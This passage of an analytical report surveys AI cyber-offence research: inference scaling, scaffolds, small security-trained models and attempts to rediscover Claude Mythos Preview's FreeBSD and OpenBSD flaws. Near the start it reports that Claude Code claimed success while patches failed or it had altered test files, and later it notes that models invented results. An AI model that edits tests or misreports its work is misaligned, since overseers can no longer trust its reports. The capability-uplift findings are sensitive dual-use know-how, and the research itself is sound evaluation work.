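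Having a model do the checking saves money but introduces errors. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Claude Code reported success on all 19 flaws, but in three cases the patched program failed its tests or the agent had altered the test files. Models can also reject correct reports. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model review its own reports, and a later review judged that 680 of the 1,232 reports the models explicitly rejected were correct. Many of the 680 duplicated reports that the model had kept, but the models discarded about a tenth of the distinct flaws they had correctly identified.

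Intrusion is different because failures on a live network, such as a crash or a burst of failed logins, may alert the defenders, who can then close the route for every later attempt. An attacker with a private copy of the software can fail thousands of times without anyone noticing. Repeated cheap attempts are therefore better suited to search and exploitation than to intrusion.

### Longer attempts

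Inference compute can also be used for longer attempts, which give an agent time to explore, notice a mistake and recover from it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve a further 8 per cent or so of the tasks. The average attempt at the higher limit cost around $10.

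With this kind of growth, each further gain takes more tokens than the last. If each doubling added 5 percentage points, going from 40 to 60 per cent would take 16 times as many tokens. Irregular, which worked with AISI on these tests, proposed using cost per success to decide when to stop. This cost is high at low token limits because very short attempts almost never succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

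AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gains by a model's time horizon, here the human working time of tasks at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the same change increased it from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

With twenty times as many tokens, the weaker model did better than the leading models did at the low limit. This is good evidence that inference compute can partly replace model quality. But the weaker model remained far behind when it had the same limit as the leading models, and AISI found that newer models generally gained more from extra tokens. An operator with a better model can also buy longer attempts.

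The gains also depend on whether the agent can test its own work. AISI found that the gains were strongest in areas such as coding, cyber and mathematics, while on a set of healthcare questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a similar contrast within security. On Cybench's hacking puzzles, larger budgets let agents explore more and gave them more chances to recover, and success rose, but on a defensive task larger budgets brought no meaningful improvement.

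A low token limit can hide an ability altogether. No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones", its 32-step simulated attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens. But a good enough model doesn't need that many tokens for many shorter tasks. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrower tests, which would take a person up to about 12 hours.

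### What better models still need

Stronger models also need less guidance from the scaffold. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested four models with different amounts of help. The minimal prompt contained only an instruction to look for vulnerabilities in a file. The detailed prompt added a table of flaw types and advice on avoiding false alarms. In the third condition, the agent also received a static-analysis tool's map of how the functions connect and where an attacker's data can flow. The results table shows the average number of security flaws found per run.

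| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

Gemma, a 31-billion-parameter model, found nearly twice as many flaws when given both the detailed prompt and the map, but GPT-5.5's total did not rise. Even with both, Gemma found less than a third as many flaws as GPT-5.5 did with the minimal prompt. Composer-2.5, a low-cost model, did about as well as GPT-5.5.

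GLM-5.1 found more than twice as many flaws with the detailed prompt but lost most of that gain when it also received the map, so more help does not always improve results. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each condition only twice, and with the minimal prompt a model's total could change by a third between runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The models also ran in different coding tools, which makes it safer to compare one model's results across conditions than to compare different models.

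SWE-Test shows a similar pattern with feedback. When Shi and colleagues removed the checker that gave agents feedback on how close they were, the pass rates of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 in Claude Code fell from 35.0 to 8.3 per cent. Qwen3.8-Max's fell only from 55.0 to 50.0 per cent, and it passed more tasks without the checker than any other model did with it.

Scaffolds help weaker models in large part by enforcing good working habits. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes software that automatically built scaffolds for two Gemma 4 models working on patches. One scaffold made the model write down its current hypothesis before every command, which raised its success rate by 32.5 percentage points. The scaffolds also led the models to test and revise their patches, but gave them no new knowledge of the flaws.

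Checks can prevent many errors in network attacks too. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) examined 193 failures by models that worked from a direct prompt, and estimated that its scaffold's checks would have caught 171 of them. These included results the models had invented and passwords they had only assumed were right. However, such checks can't catch a model's failure to try an attack technique.

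Tools complement model quality. Even a strong model can't test an exploit without somewhere to run it, and a stronger model may make better use of the tools it has. Google's Naptime tools, for example, helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo on buffer overflows. Detailed guidance is closer to a substitute for model quality, and it loses value as models improve.

This would explain why scaffolds became simpler while results improved between Naptime and Anthropic's work with Mythos Preview. The choice of scaffold still matters, as the gap between Claude Code and Terminus 2 shows. Galea Curmi and Wilde also note that XBOW had to change its prompts before a newer Claude model, Opus 4.7, showed its full gains.

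Fort's argument that the system matters more than the model therefore fits weaker models better than stronger ones. Someone with a strong model can get far with a standard coding agent, a copy of the target and a reliable way to check results. With a small model, success depends much more on a scaffold that suits it and on whether the model has some chance of finding the flaw.

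## Can small specialised models do the work?

Small models with extra security training have matched or approached some frontier models at recognising flaws and at narrow forms of search, and one has come close on a single step of an intrusion. There appears to be no comparable result for exploiting well-defended real software or for carrying out a whole attack on a network. Training the small models also depended on large ones, which wrote many of the training examples.

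Developers usually specialise a model through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example solutions, often written by a stronger "teacher" model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that earn a high reward, as with Team Atlanta's small Llama. Both methods start from a base model that has already had general training.

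### Recognition

*VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on recognition. It started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters, and about 13,000 code samples, roughly half of which contained a flaw.

Two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, each analysed every sample eight times, and the researchers kept the shortest analysis that reached the correct verdict. If every attempt failed, they gave the models written advice on that category of flaw and asked again, which produced about 30 per cent more usable examples. For file-path flaws, for instance, the advice was to check whether a path could lead outside its permitted folder. The researchers then trained the small model on the analyses, and afterwards on shorter summaries of them, without showing it the advice.

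In the main test, a model received one or more functions and had to decide whether they contained a flaw and, if so, which category it belonged to. VulnLLM-R scored higher in Python, C and C++, and Java than its two teacher models and two leading commercial models of early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The comparison favours VulnLLM-R somewhat, because the test samples came largely from the same collections as its training samples. Nie and colleagues removed overlapping passages, but a model can still learn what kind of code a collection tends to label as vulnerable. The Java results are also weaker evidence of generalisation than they seem. Nie and colleagues point out that VulnLLM-R was not trained on Java, but all the Java samples came from Juliet, a set of test programs whose C and C++ versions were in the training data.

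### Search

Nie and colleagues also built a scaffold for searching whole projects. A static-analysis tool maps which functions call which. The scaffold shows VulnLLM-R each function that outside input can reach, with up to three routes to it through the code. The model can request other functions by name before it gives a verdict. The researchers trained it further for this stage on examples of tool use generated by o3.

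The researchers tested VulnLLM-R on five projects from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and ran o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same scaffold. VulnLLM-R found a comparable share of the known flaws and raised fewer false alarms. In FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, Claude flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions. A list that long is unusable, so VulnLLM-R's lower false-alarm rate matters more than the similar number of flaws it found.

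VulnLLM-R missed more flaws in the web server nginx than the commercial models did. Some of the flaws in nginx depended on distant parts of the code. The commercial models sometimes identified these without seeing the relevant code, apparently because their training had covered how nginx works.

The system also found 15 zero-days in the current versions of five popular projects. Small models can therefore find unknown flaws in real software if a scaffold takes them through the code one function at a time. Nie and colleagues did not run o3 or Claude on those five projects, so the zero-days do not show how the models compare.

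In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026), mostly at the networking company Cisco, trained much smaller models to find the files that contain a flaw. The models have 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each gets a general description of one category of flaw and can search and read the code, but not run it. On the photo server, the model would be told only that the code contained a buffer overflow somewhere, and it would have to name the file that copies captions.

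Vijay and colleagues started from IBM's Granite 4.0 models, which scored close to zero on this task. In the first stage, the models learned from worked examples. About 85 per cent of these, all written by OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, covered security reasoning and general research. The rest showed how to explore code through a terminal. In the second stage, the models practised on real codebases with known flaws and earned rewards mainly for naming the right files. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.198 after the first stage and 0.223 after the second.

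The score, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the named files that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of the vulnerable files that the model named.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Vijay and colleagues calculated F1 for each of 500 tasks from 290 real codebases and took the average. Every model could use 15 terminal commands per task. If a flaw spans two files and a model names three, one of them correctly, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4.

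| Model | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | undisclosed | 0.229 |
| Antares-3B | 3 billion | 0.223 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | undisclosed | 0.221 |
| Antares-1B | 1 billion | 0.209 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 0.186 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 0.152 |
| Antares-350M | 350 million | 0.135 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.101 |
| Semgrep, a static-analysis tool | – | 0.086 |
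| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 0.048 |

Antares-3B effectively tied with GPT-5.5 and beat an open-weight model about 250 times its size. The whole test cost less than $1 (under $0.002 a task) for Antares-3B on a rented processor, compared with $141 (about $0.28 a task) for GPT-5.5.

But 0.223 is a low score, the same as a model would get by naming exactly the right files in 22 per cent of tasks and no right files in the others. GPT-5.5 and the model that tied with it therefore both usually failed.

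Some of the general models' scores also look too low to reflect only their skill with code. GPT-5 scored half as much as the smaller GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.098. Antares was trained with the same tools and almost the same limit on commands, whereas the test was the general models' first exposure to these rules, so part of Antares's advantage probably comes from familiarity with the format. Extra commands would not have helped GPT-5.5 much, though. Its score rose only slightly with 30 commands and dropped sharply with 100.

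The average also combines very different results for small and large codebases. On the 20 tasks with less than 100 kilobytes of code, Antares-3B scored 0.828, higher than any general model. On the 223 tasks with more than 10 megabytes, GPT-5.5 outscored it. A model can cover most of a small codebase in 15 commands. In a large one, many pieces of suspicious-looking code are harmless, and the model has to work out which one matters. Operating systems such as OpenBSD, where Mythos Preview made some of its best-known finds, are far larger than 10 megabytes.

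Every task also contained a flaw of the category described. Vijay and colleagues did not run the benchmark's second part, in which a model sees repaired code and should report nothing. Their results therefore do not show how many false alarms Antares would raise across a mostly sound codebase.

Antares only identifies files that may contain a vulnerability. Someone would still have to find the faulty line, build an input that reaches it and turn the resulting error into an attack. Its most natural use is as a low-compute first pass to narrow the search for a stronger model. Theori's RoboDuck similarly used low-compute scores to choose which reports to investigate. Cisco released the two smaller Antares models but kept the 3-billion-parameter one for internal use.

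### Exploitation

Most research on training small models to exploit flaws uses hacking puzzles. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on these puzzles without running any of them. They collected 6,188 solutions that contestants had published and had DeepSeek-V3 act out each one. One copy of the model played the contestant, and another, which could see the published solution, played the computer and sometimes gave hints. This produced 9,464 simulated solutions for training.

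In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), the same researchers instead set up 658 real puzzles and had DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder attempt them, with published solutions as hints where available. They kept at most two successful attempts per puzzle and removed the hints, leaving 486 examples.

The table shows the share of puzzles solved on three benchmarks, none of which overlapped with the training puzzles.

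| Model | School level (91) | University level (192) | Professional level (40) | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, CTF-Dojo training | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, Cyber-Zero training | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.8% | 18.2% | 30.0% | 39.0% |

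Training on only 486 examples closed about two-thirds of the gap between Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But half of the 32 extra puzzles it solved after training were school-level. At the professional level, it solved 7 of 40, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 10 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 12. The specialised model was therefore somewhat behind two Claude models that were older than the study and no longer at the frontier.

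Larger models still did better after the extra training. The 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 solved 23.2, 29.1 and 33.4 per cent of the puzzles after training on the Cyber-Zero examples. The trained 8-billion model did about as well as the untrained 32-billion one, so on these puzzles the training helped roughly as much as a fourfold increase in parameters.

Other kinds of specialisation can reduce performance. Zhuo and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained for software engineering, and it solved 12.7 per cent of the puzzles, against 23.2 per cent for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. A likely explanation is that narrow training on one kind of coding task damaged the model's ability to handle others. This would reconcile the result with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, in which hacking skill came with general gains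 in coding.

Training has brought one small model close to the level of frontier models on puzzles. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and raised its success rate on one set of puzzles from 72.4 to 85.7 per cent, about 2 points below GPT-4o. In another comparison, training raised the model's successes from 5 to 17 and it slightly outperformed GPT-5, but with so few successes, chance could easily account for its lead.

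Larger gains on real software have come from larger models. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAegis from a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. They tested it on CyberGym, where an agent gets a codebase and a description of a known flaw in it, and must write an input that triggers the flaw in the unpatched version but not in the patched one. OpenAegis solved 58.1 per cent of tasks, with an hour allowed for each, up from 29.6 per cent before training. Its teacher model, GLM-5.2, solved 43.3 per cent, and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 solved 51.7 per cent.

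OpenAegis is specialised but not small, and its training used 256 processors. Yang and colleagues compared it only with open-weight models. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the same benchmark for three fine-tuned open models with 27 to 122 billion parameters. The best of them scored 63.2 per cent, which put it tenth on the public leaderboard.

CyberGym tests only for a proof of vulnerability, which is well short of the working attacks tested in ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6 on those two benchmarks. None of these studies tested a small specialised model on attacks of that kind. Google's Flash Cyber did build a reliable exploit, but Google has not disclosed the model's size.

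### OpenAI's attempt to train for maximum capability

The main evidence against specialisation comes from OpenAI. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the company's attempt to estimate, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, how dangerous someone else could make it. The researchers trained the model as they thought an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing would. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, 264 hacking puzzles, a terminal with security tools and a web browser.

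After the training, the model's score on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model imitate a stronger internal model's solutions and letting it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level set.

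On five cyber ranges, the trained model and o3 both failed every time unless they received hints. The ranges were too hard for any model in the study, so they cannot show whether a specialised model is worse at intrusion than a frontier model. The puzzle scores are better evidence, because o3 scored higher than the trained model on the puzzles.

In most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw, the model wasted time on slow commands, misused tools or dropped promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so it had little left to learn from 264 more exercises. In the CTF-Dojo study, Qwen3-32B started from a much lower level and had more room to improve. On this view, fine-tuning mostly helps a model catch up on skills that its developer neglected.

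CyberFactory's result suggests that training can improve capability more than OpenAI found, since it nearly doubled the score of a large and fairly recent model. The two studies used different tests, but their data also differed greatly, as Yang and colleagues built their examples from real vulnerabilities, whereas OpenAI's training set had no real-world zero-days. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data was small and incomplete and that a better scaffold might have helped. OpenAI also had an interest in a reassuring answer, because the study contributed to its decision to release the model.

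### Intrusion

The strongest result for a small model on any part of an intrusion is for getting from an ordinary user's account to full control of a machine, which attackers often need to do after breaking in. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to do this on Linux. They first trained it on 2,000 solutions written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, then had it practise on machines that a program generated with random names, passwords and settings.

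The test had 12 scenarios, each with a planted weakness, and every model tried each scenario ten times. A round is one call to the model plus the commands it requests.

| Model | Success within 5 rounds | Success within 20 rounds | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, no extra training | – | 40.8% | $0.004 |
| After imitation | – | 79.2% | $0.003 |
| After imitation and practice | 78.3% | 93.3% | $0.002 |
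| Gemma 4 31B | – | 80.8% | about $0.012 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.7% | 100% | $0.176 |

A model that cost about $121 to train and fits on one consumer graphics card performed nearly as well as a leading commercial model, and beat it when both had to work quickly. This comparison is much more current than those for VulnLLM-R or CTF-Dojo.

However, the model had trained on the same kinds of weakness found in ten of the scenarios, though the details differed. Normann and colleagues withheld one kind from training, which involved escaping from a container, a sealed-off environment within a machine. The trained model succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts at that scenario, which accounted for all of its failures. Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B, neither of which had the special training, each succeeded in all ten attempts. The small model had learned a set of techniques thoroughly but couldn't reliably work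 out a new one, which an attacker on an unfamiliar network may need to do.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports a consistent finding that small specialised models can match or exceed much larger general ones at penetration testing. In one of its examples, a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed Llama-3-70B on a test of penetration-testing reasoning. In another, Qwen3-32B completed 72.7 per cent of the tasks in the AutoPenBench benchmark after training on 1,000 walkthroughs, more than double its rate before the training. *xOffense* (2025) also reports that a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B beat Llama 3.1 405B.

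These results show that training can make up for a large difference in parameter count. They are weak evidence about frontier models, because the Llama models date from 2024 and were well behind the models that later completed AISI's ranges. None of these studies shows a small specialised model completing a range like "The Last Ones".

### The larger models behind the small ones

A specialised model's low training bill leaves out the cost of its base model. The CTF-Dojo examples were at most 32,768 tokens long, and Qwen3-32B went through all 486 of them twice, or about 32 million tokens. By the usual estimate, that training took at most

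6 × (32 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^18 FLOP.

Training a base model of the same size on just one trillion tokens, very few by current standards, would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 30,000 times as much as the security training. The security training took so little compute because the base model could already read code, use a terminal and follow instructions.

Training these models also relies on teacher models, which is easy to overlook. The table compares each trained model with its base model and with the main teacher that has a score on the same test.

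| Trained model | Test | Base model | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antares-3B | Finding vulnerable files, F1 | near 0 | 0.223 | gpt-oss-120b: 0.069 |
| CTF-Dojo-32B | Hacking puzzles | 22.0% | 31.9% | DeepSeek-V3: 30.3% |
| Cyber-Zero-32B | Hacking puzzles | 22.0% | 33.4% | DeepSeek-V3: 30.3% |
| OpenAegis | Triggering known flaws | 29.6% | 58.1% | GLM-5.2: 43.3% |
| Normann and colleagues' 4B model | Gaining full control of a machine | 40.8% | 93.3% | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 99.2% |

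Four of the five students outscored their teachers, and so did VulnLLM-R. This is possible because the researchers let the teacher try repeatedly, often with hints or written advice, and kept only the successes for the student to learn from. Antares also learned from its own practice. A small model can therefore surpass its teacher at a narrow task that a program can check.

But the teacher has to succeed sometimes, or there are no successful examples to train on. Normann and colleagues similarly note that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs occasionally. If a teacher in the table could never carry out a complete attack on a hardened network, it could not supply many examples of one. Small models may therefore gain such abilities only after some larger model has them.

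Larger models also did work that doesn't appear in the table. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the files needed to set up CTF-Dojo's puzzles, and GPT-4.1 wrote the patches that determined the rewards for Team Atlanta's Llama. o3 taught VulnLLM-R to use tools because the open-weight teachers were worse at it. All the teachers named here except o3 and GPT-4.1 are open-weight, so anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them to train other models.

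## Did small general models find the same bugs as Claude Mythos?

When shown the relevant code, small general models without the security training described in the last section recognised some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In a scaffold that fed them one file at a time, they also found a few previously unknown bugs in FreeBSD, along with many false alarms that people or stronger models had to rule out. Nobody has shown a small general model building attacks like Mythos Preview's.

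### AISLE's first test

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Within two days, Fort had published a test of whether other models could find the flaws Anthropic had showcased. He gave eight models only the function that contained the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, a buffer overflow. Each model got a single call with no tools. All eight found the overflow, including GPT-OSS-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

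The prompt also explained that the function handled data from the network and that the sender of a message could set the length of one field. The eight models weren't all small, either, since one was DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion total parameters.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. It depends on how the code compares numbers that wrap round to zero after reaching their maximum, and the prompt included an instruction to consider wraparound. GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, identified the core of the flaw and proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Kimi K2 identified most of it. The other six did not, and Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, described the OpenBSD code as robust. Each model was called only once, so some of these results could be due to chance.

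Fort also asked seven of the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which defences were missing. All seven outlined a plausible approach. When he described a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome, none reached the same solution, though several suggested others. He didn't test any of their suggestions, so this part of the study measured only how well the models discuss exploitation.

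Fort took these results as support for his view that the advantage lies in the system, not the model. He called them an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, but argued that a good scaffold would narrow down the code in much the same way. Some press coverage was less careful, such as The Decoder's headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, although the article itself included most of the caveats.

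### Why recognition is not search

A reader soon pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. On 9 April, Fort added a test that ran six models three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. If a model gives the same answer for both versions, its success on the old code is weak evidence that it understood the flaw.

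False alarms like these matter far more in a whole codebase. Take the earlier example of 10,000 functions, but suppose that 5 are flawed and that the model detects 90 per cent of them, while still flagging 5 per cent of sound ones. On average it produces

0.90 × 5 = 4.5 true findings

0.05 × 9,995 ≈ 500 false alarms.

Fewer than 1 in 100 of its reports identify a real bug. If an expert needs half an hour for each report, checking them all takes about 250 hours, or six working weeks. Detecting every bug would add only half a finding on average, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent would save about 225 of those hours.

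Anthropic's contractors mostly agreed with Mythos Preview's severity ratings, but Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that the false alarm rate in the model's unfiltered output is unknown. The public evidence therefore can't show how much better Mythos Preview is than small models at avoiding false alarms.

### Tests on whole files

Two security companies soon tried larger models on whole files. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026), published on 14 April, used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent. The model first split the file into parts (42 for the FreeBSD file), and then a separate session examined each part and could look at other files. Three days later, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported testing five models with a simple prompt to find the vulnerability, first in the whole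 file and then in the flawed function alone.

The table shows the two models that both companies tested. For Semgrep, it counts runs in which the model's main finding was in the right function and explained at least part of the flaw. For Vidoc, it counts runs that identified the same underlying flaw.

| Test | What the model saw | Opus 4.6, FreeBSD | Opus 4.6, OpenBSD | GPT-5.4, FreeBSD | GPT-5.4, OpenBSD |
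|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Whole file | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep | Flawed function only | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Vidoc Security | File divided into parts | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models no longer found the flaws reliably when they had to search a whole file in one go. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight whole-file runs, but only after identifying something else as the flaw. When given only the relevant function, both models did much better, although only one of their 16 answers on OpenBSD covered all three parts of the explanation. Semgrep's summary says that no model found either flaw without extremely revealing hints. Its whole-file results support that, but its results on the single FreeBSD function do not.

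Vidoc's method recovered much of the lost performance. Opus 4.6 went from missing the OpenBSD flaw every time to finding it every time, which supports Fort's point about scaffolds. But Vidoc had chosen the right file in advance and did not report in its post how many false alarms the other parts produced. Of the other showcase flaws, both models found one in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs, but only came close to finding those in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another cryptography library.

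Neither study tested a small model. The two other models that Semgrep labeled open-source were DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, and Qwen came close to Opus 4.6 on single functions. Both companies also had products to promote. Vidoc sells a tool for finding and fixing flaws and argues that companies need such tools around their models. Semgrep sells a code scanner and recommends using conventional analysis to choose the code that a model examines.

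A university test in May shows more directly how models perform without hints. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. The models could read and search the code but not change it, and each had three attempts at each flaw. They succeeded in 6 of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 had five of the successes, three on FreeBSD and two on a flaw in FFmpeg.

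Kimi K2, which had recognised the FreeBSD flaw and most of the OpenBSD one in Fort's test, found none of the six. It submitted more candidates than either other model, but they were all wrong. Its 18 attempts cost $3.50 in total, compared with $61 for GPT-5.5, so an operator could have run it about 17 times as often for the same money. David and Gervais didn't test whether that would have helped. They call the third model Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they give belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so its single success is weak evidence about newer Claude models.

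### AISLE's reply

About a week after Anthropic's announcement, Fort's *System Over Model* responded to the objection that he had done the searching for the models. He built a simple scanner that goes through every file in a codebase. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, uses it to look for flaws, and then reviews its findings over several rounds, searching the text of the whole codebase to check them. The model never runs code or decides where to look next.

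Fort first tested the scanner on the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the fix. He had already tested three of the models on the function alone.

| Model | Active parameters | Function alone: flaw found | Function alone: false alarm after fix | Scanner: flaw found | Scanner: false alarm after fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3.6 billion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
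| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.1 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

False alarms about this flaw fell from four to one, while detections fell from nine to six. The scanner therefore made the models more selective but more likely to miss flaws, though the larger amount of code could also explain some of the misses.

He then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model OpenAI offered. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had passed the scanner's checks. Fort ranked them by confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 by hand with the help of coding assistants. Several were real bugs. The maintainer of the affected code confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another, a memory flaw about 26 years old. All of AISLE's tests that weekend, including a scan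 of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model calls.

This is real search by a small model, with people and other models doing the final checking. It doesn't show that the scan would have led Fort to the flaw Mythos Preview found. He argues that the scanner treats each file independently, so scanning more files wouldn't change the result for the vulnerable one. That is true of detection, but scanning more files also produces more false alarms, which could push the real flaw out of the 30 to 40 findings that someone reads. He also doesn't report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw this way.

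clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, by the security researcher John McIntosh, shows how serious that competition can be. McIntosh ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models that fit on a consumer graphics card. Gemma 4 31B produced 30 findings and GPT-OSS-20b produced 21, and neither list included Mythos Preview's flaw. McIntosh checked all 30 of Gemma's findings and only one was real, an unrelated bug.

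The misses were partly bad luck. When McIntosh ran Gemma on the vulnerable file another 17 times, it caught the flaw every time, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14 repeated reviews. The false alarms were more persistent. He added a step in which the same model checked whether an attacker could actually reach the suspicious code, which cut the lists to 5 and 4 findings. In separate tests, this step kept the real flaw five times out of five. At Gemma's filtered rate, the rest of the kernel would still produce about 3,500 findings to read. This estimate is rough because network code probably produces more reports than most code. McIntosh teaches paid courses on building such systems.

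If a second check of this kind keeps 90 per cent of the true findings and rejects 95 per cent of the false ones, the 4.5 true findings and 500 false alarms from the earlier example become about 4 and 25. An expert could read those in two days. But this assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which is less likely when the same model does both.

AISLE's commercial system has a much stronger record than this simple scanner. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts more than 200 flaws found by the system that have entries in the public vulnerability catalogue. AISLE was credited with 20 of the 23 flaws disclosed across three OpenSSL security releases. AISLE and Anthropic each found three flaws in FreeBSD, and AISLE found all of its own after the developers had fixed Anthropic's showcase flaw. Fort later added that AISLE found six catalogued flaws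 in curl that Mythos Preview missed.

Maintainers accepted these reports, which is good evidence that a company can find serious flaws without Mythos Preview. The reports provide little evidence about small models, because AISLE has used many models, including Anthropic's, and does not say which model found which flaw. The simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 OpenSSL flaws that the commercial system had found. A better scaffold or better models could explain the difference. The totals also don't show how much effort each company put into each project.

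### Later tests on local models

A small model has to be able to operate its scaffold as well as read code. Niels Provos, who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, reported in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw in an early version of his scaffold. Confirming the flaw required Claude Opus 4.6 and some steering from him. The open-weight GLM 5.1 later found an 18-year-old flaw in another library without such steering, but a small distilled Qwen model couldn't run the workflow. AISLE's scanner requires much less of the model, which may be why GPT-5.4-nano could use it even though it often formatted its output incorrectly.

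Security Research Labs (SRLabs), a consultancy, tried a similar division of work on two web applications. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl describes running a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, on a laptop to read the code and the output of standard security tools. A Claude model wrote the instructions for each step from file names and other metadata, then merged the results into a report.

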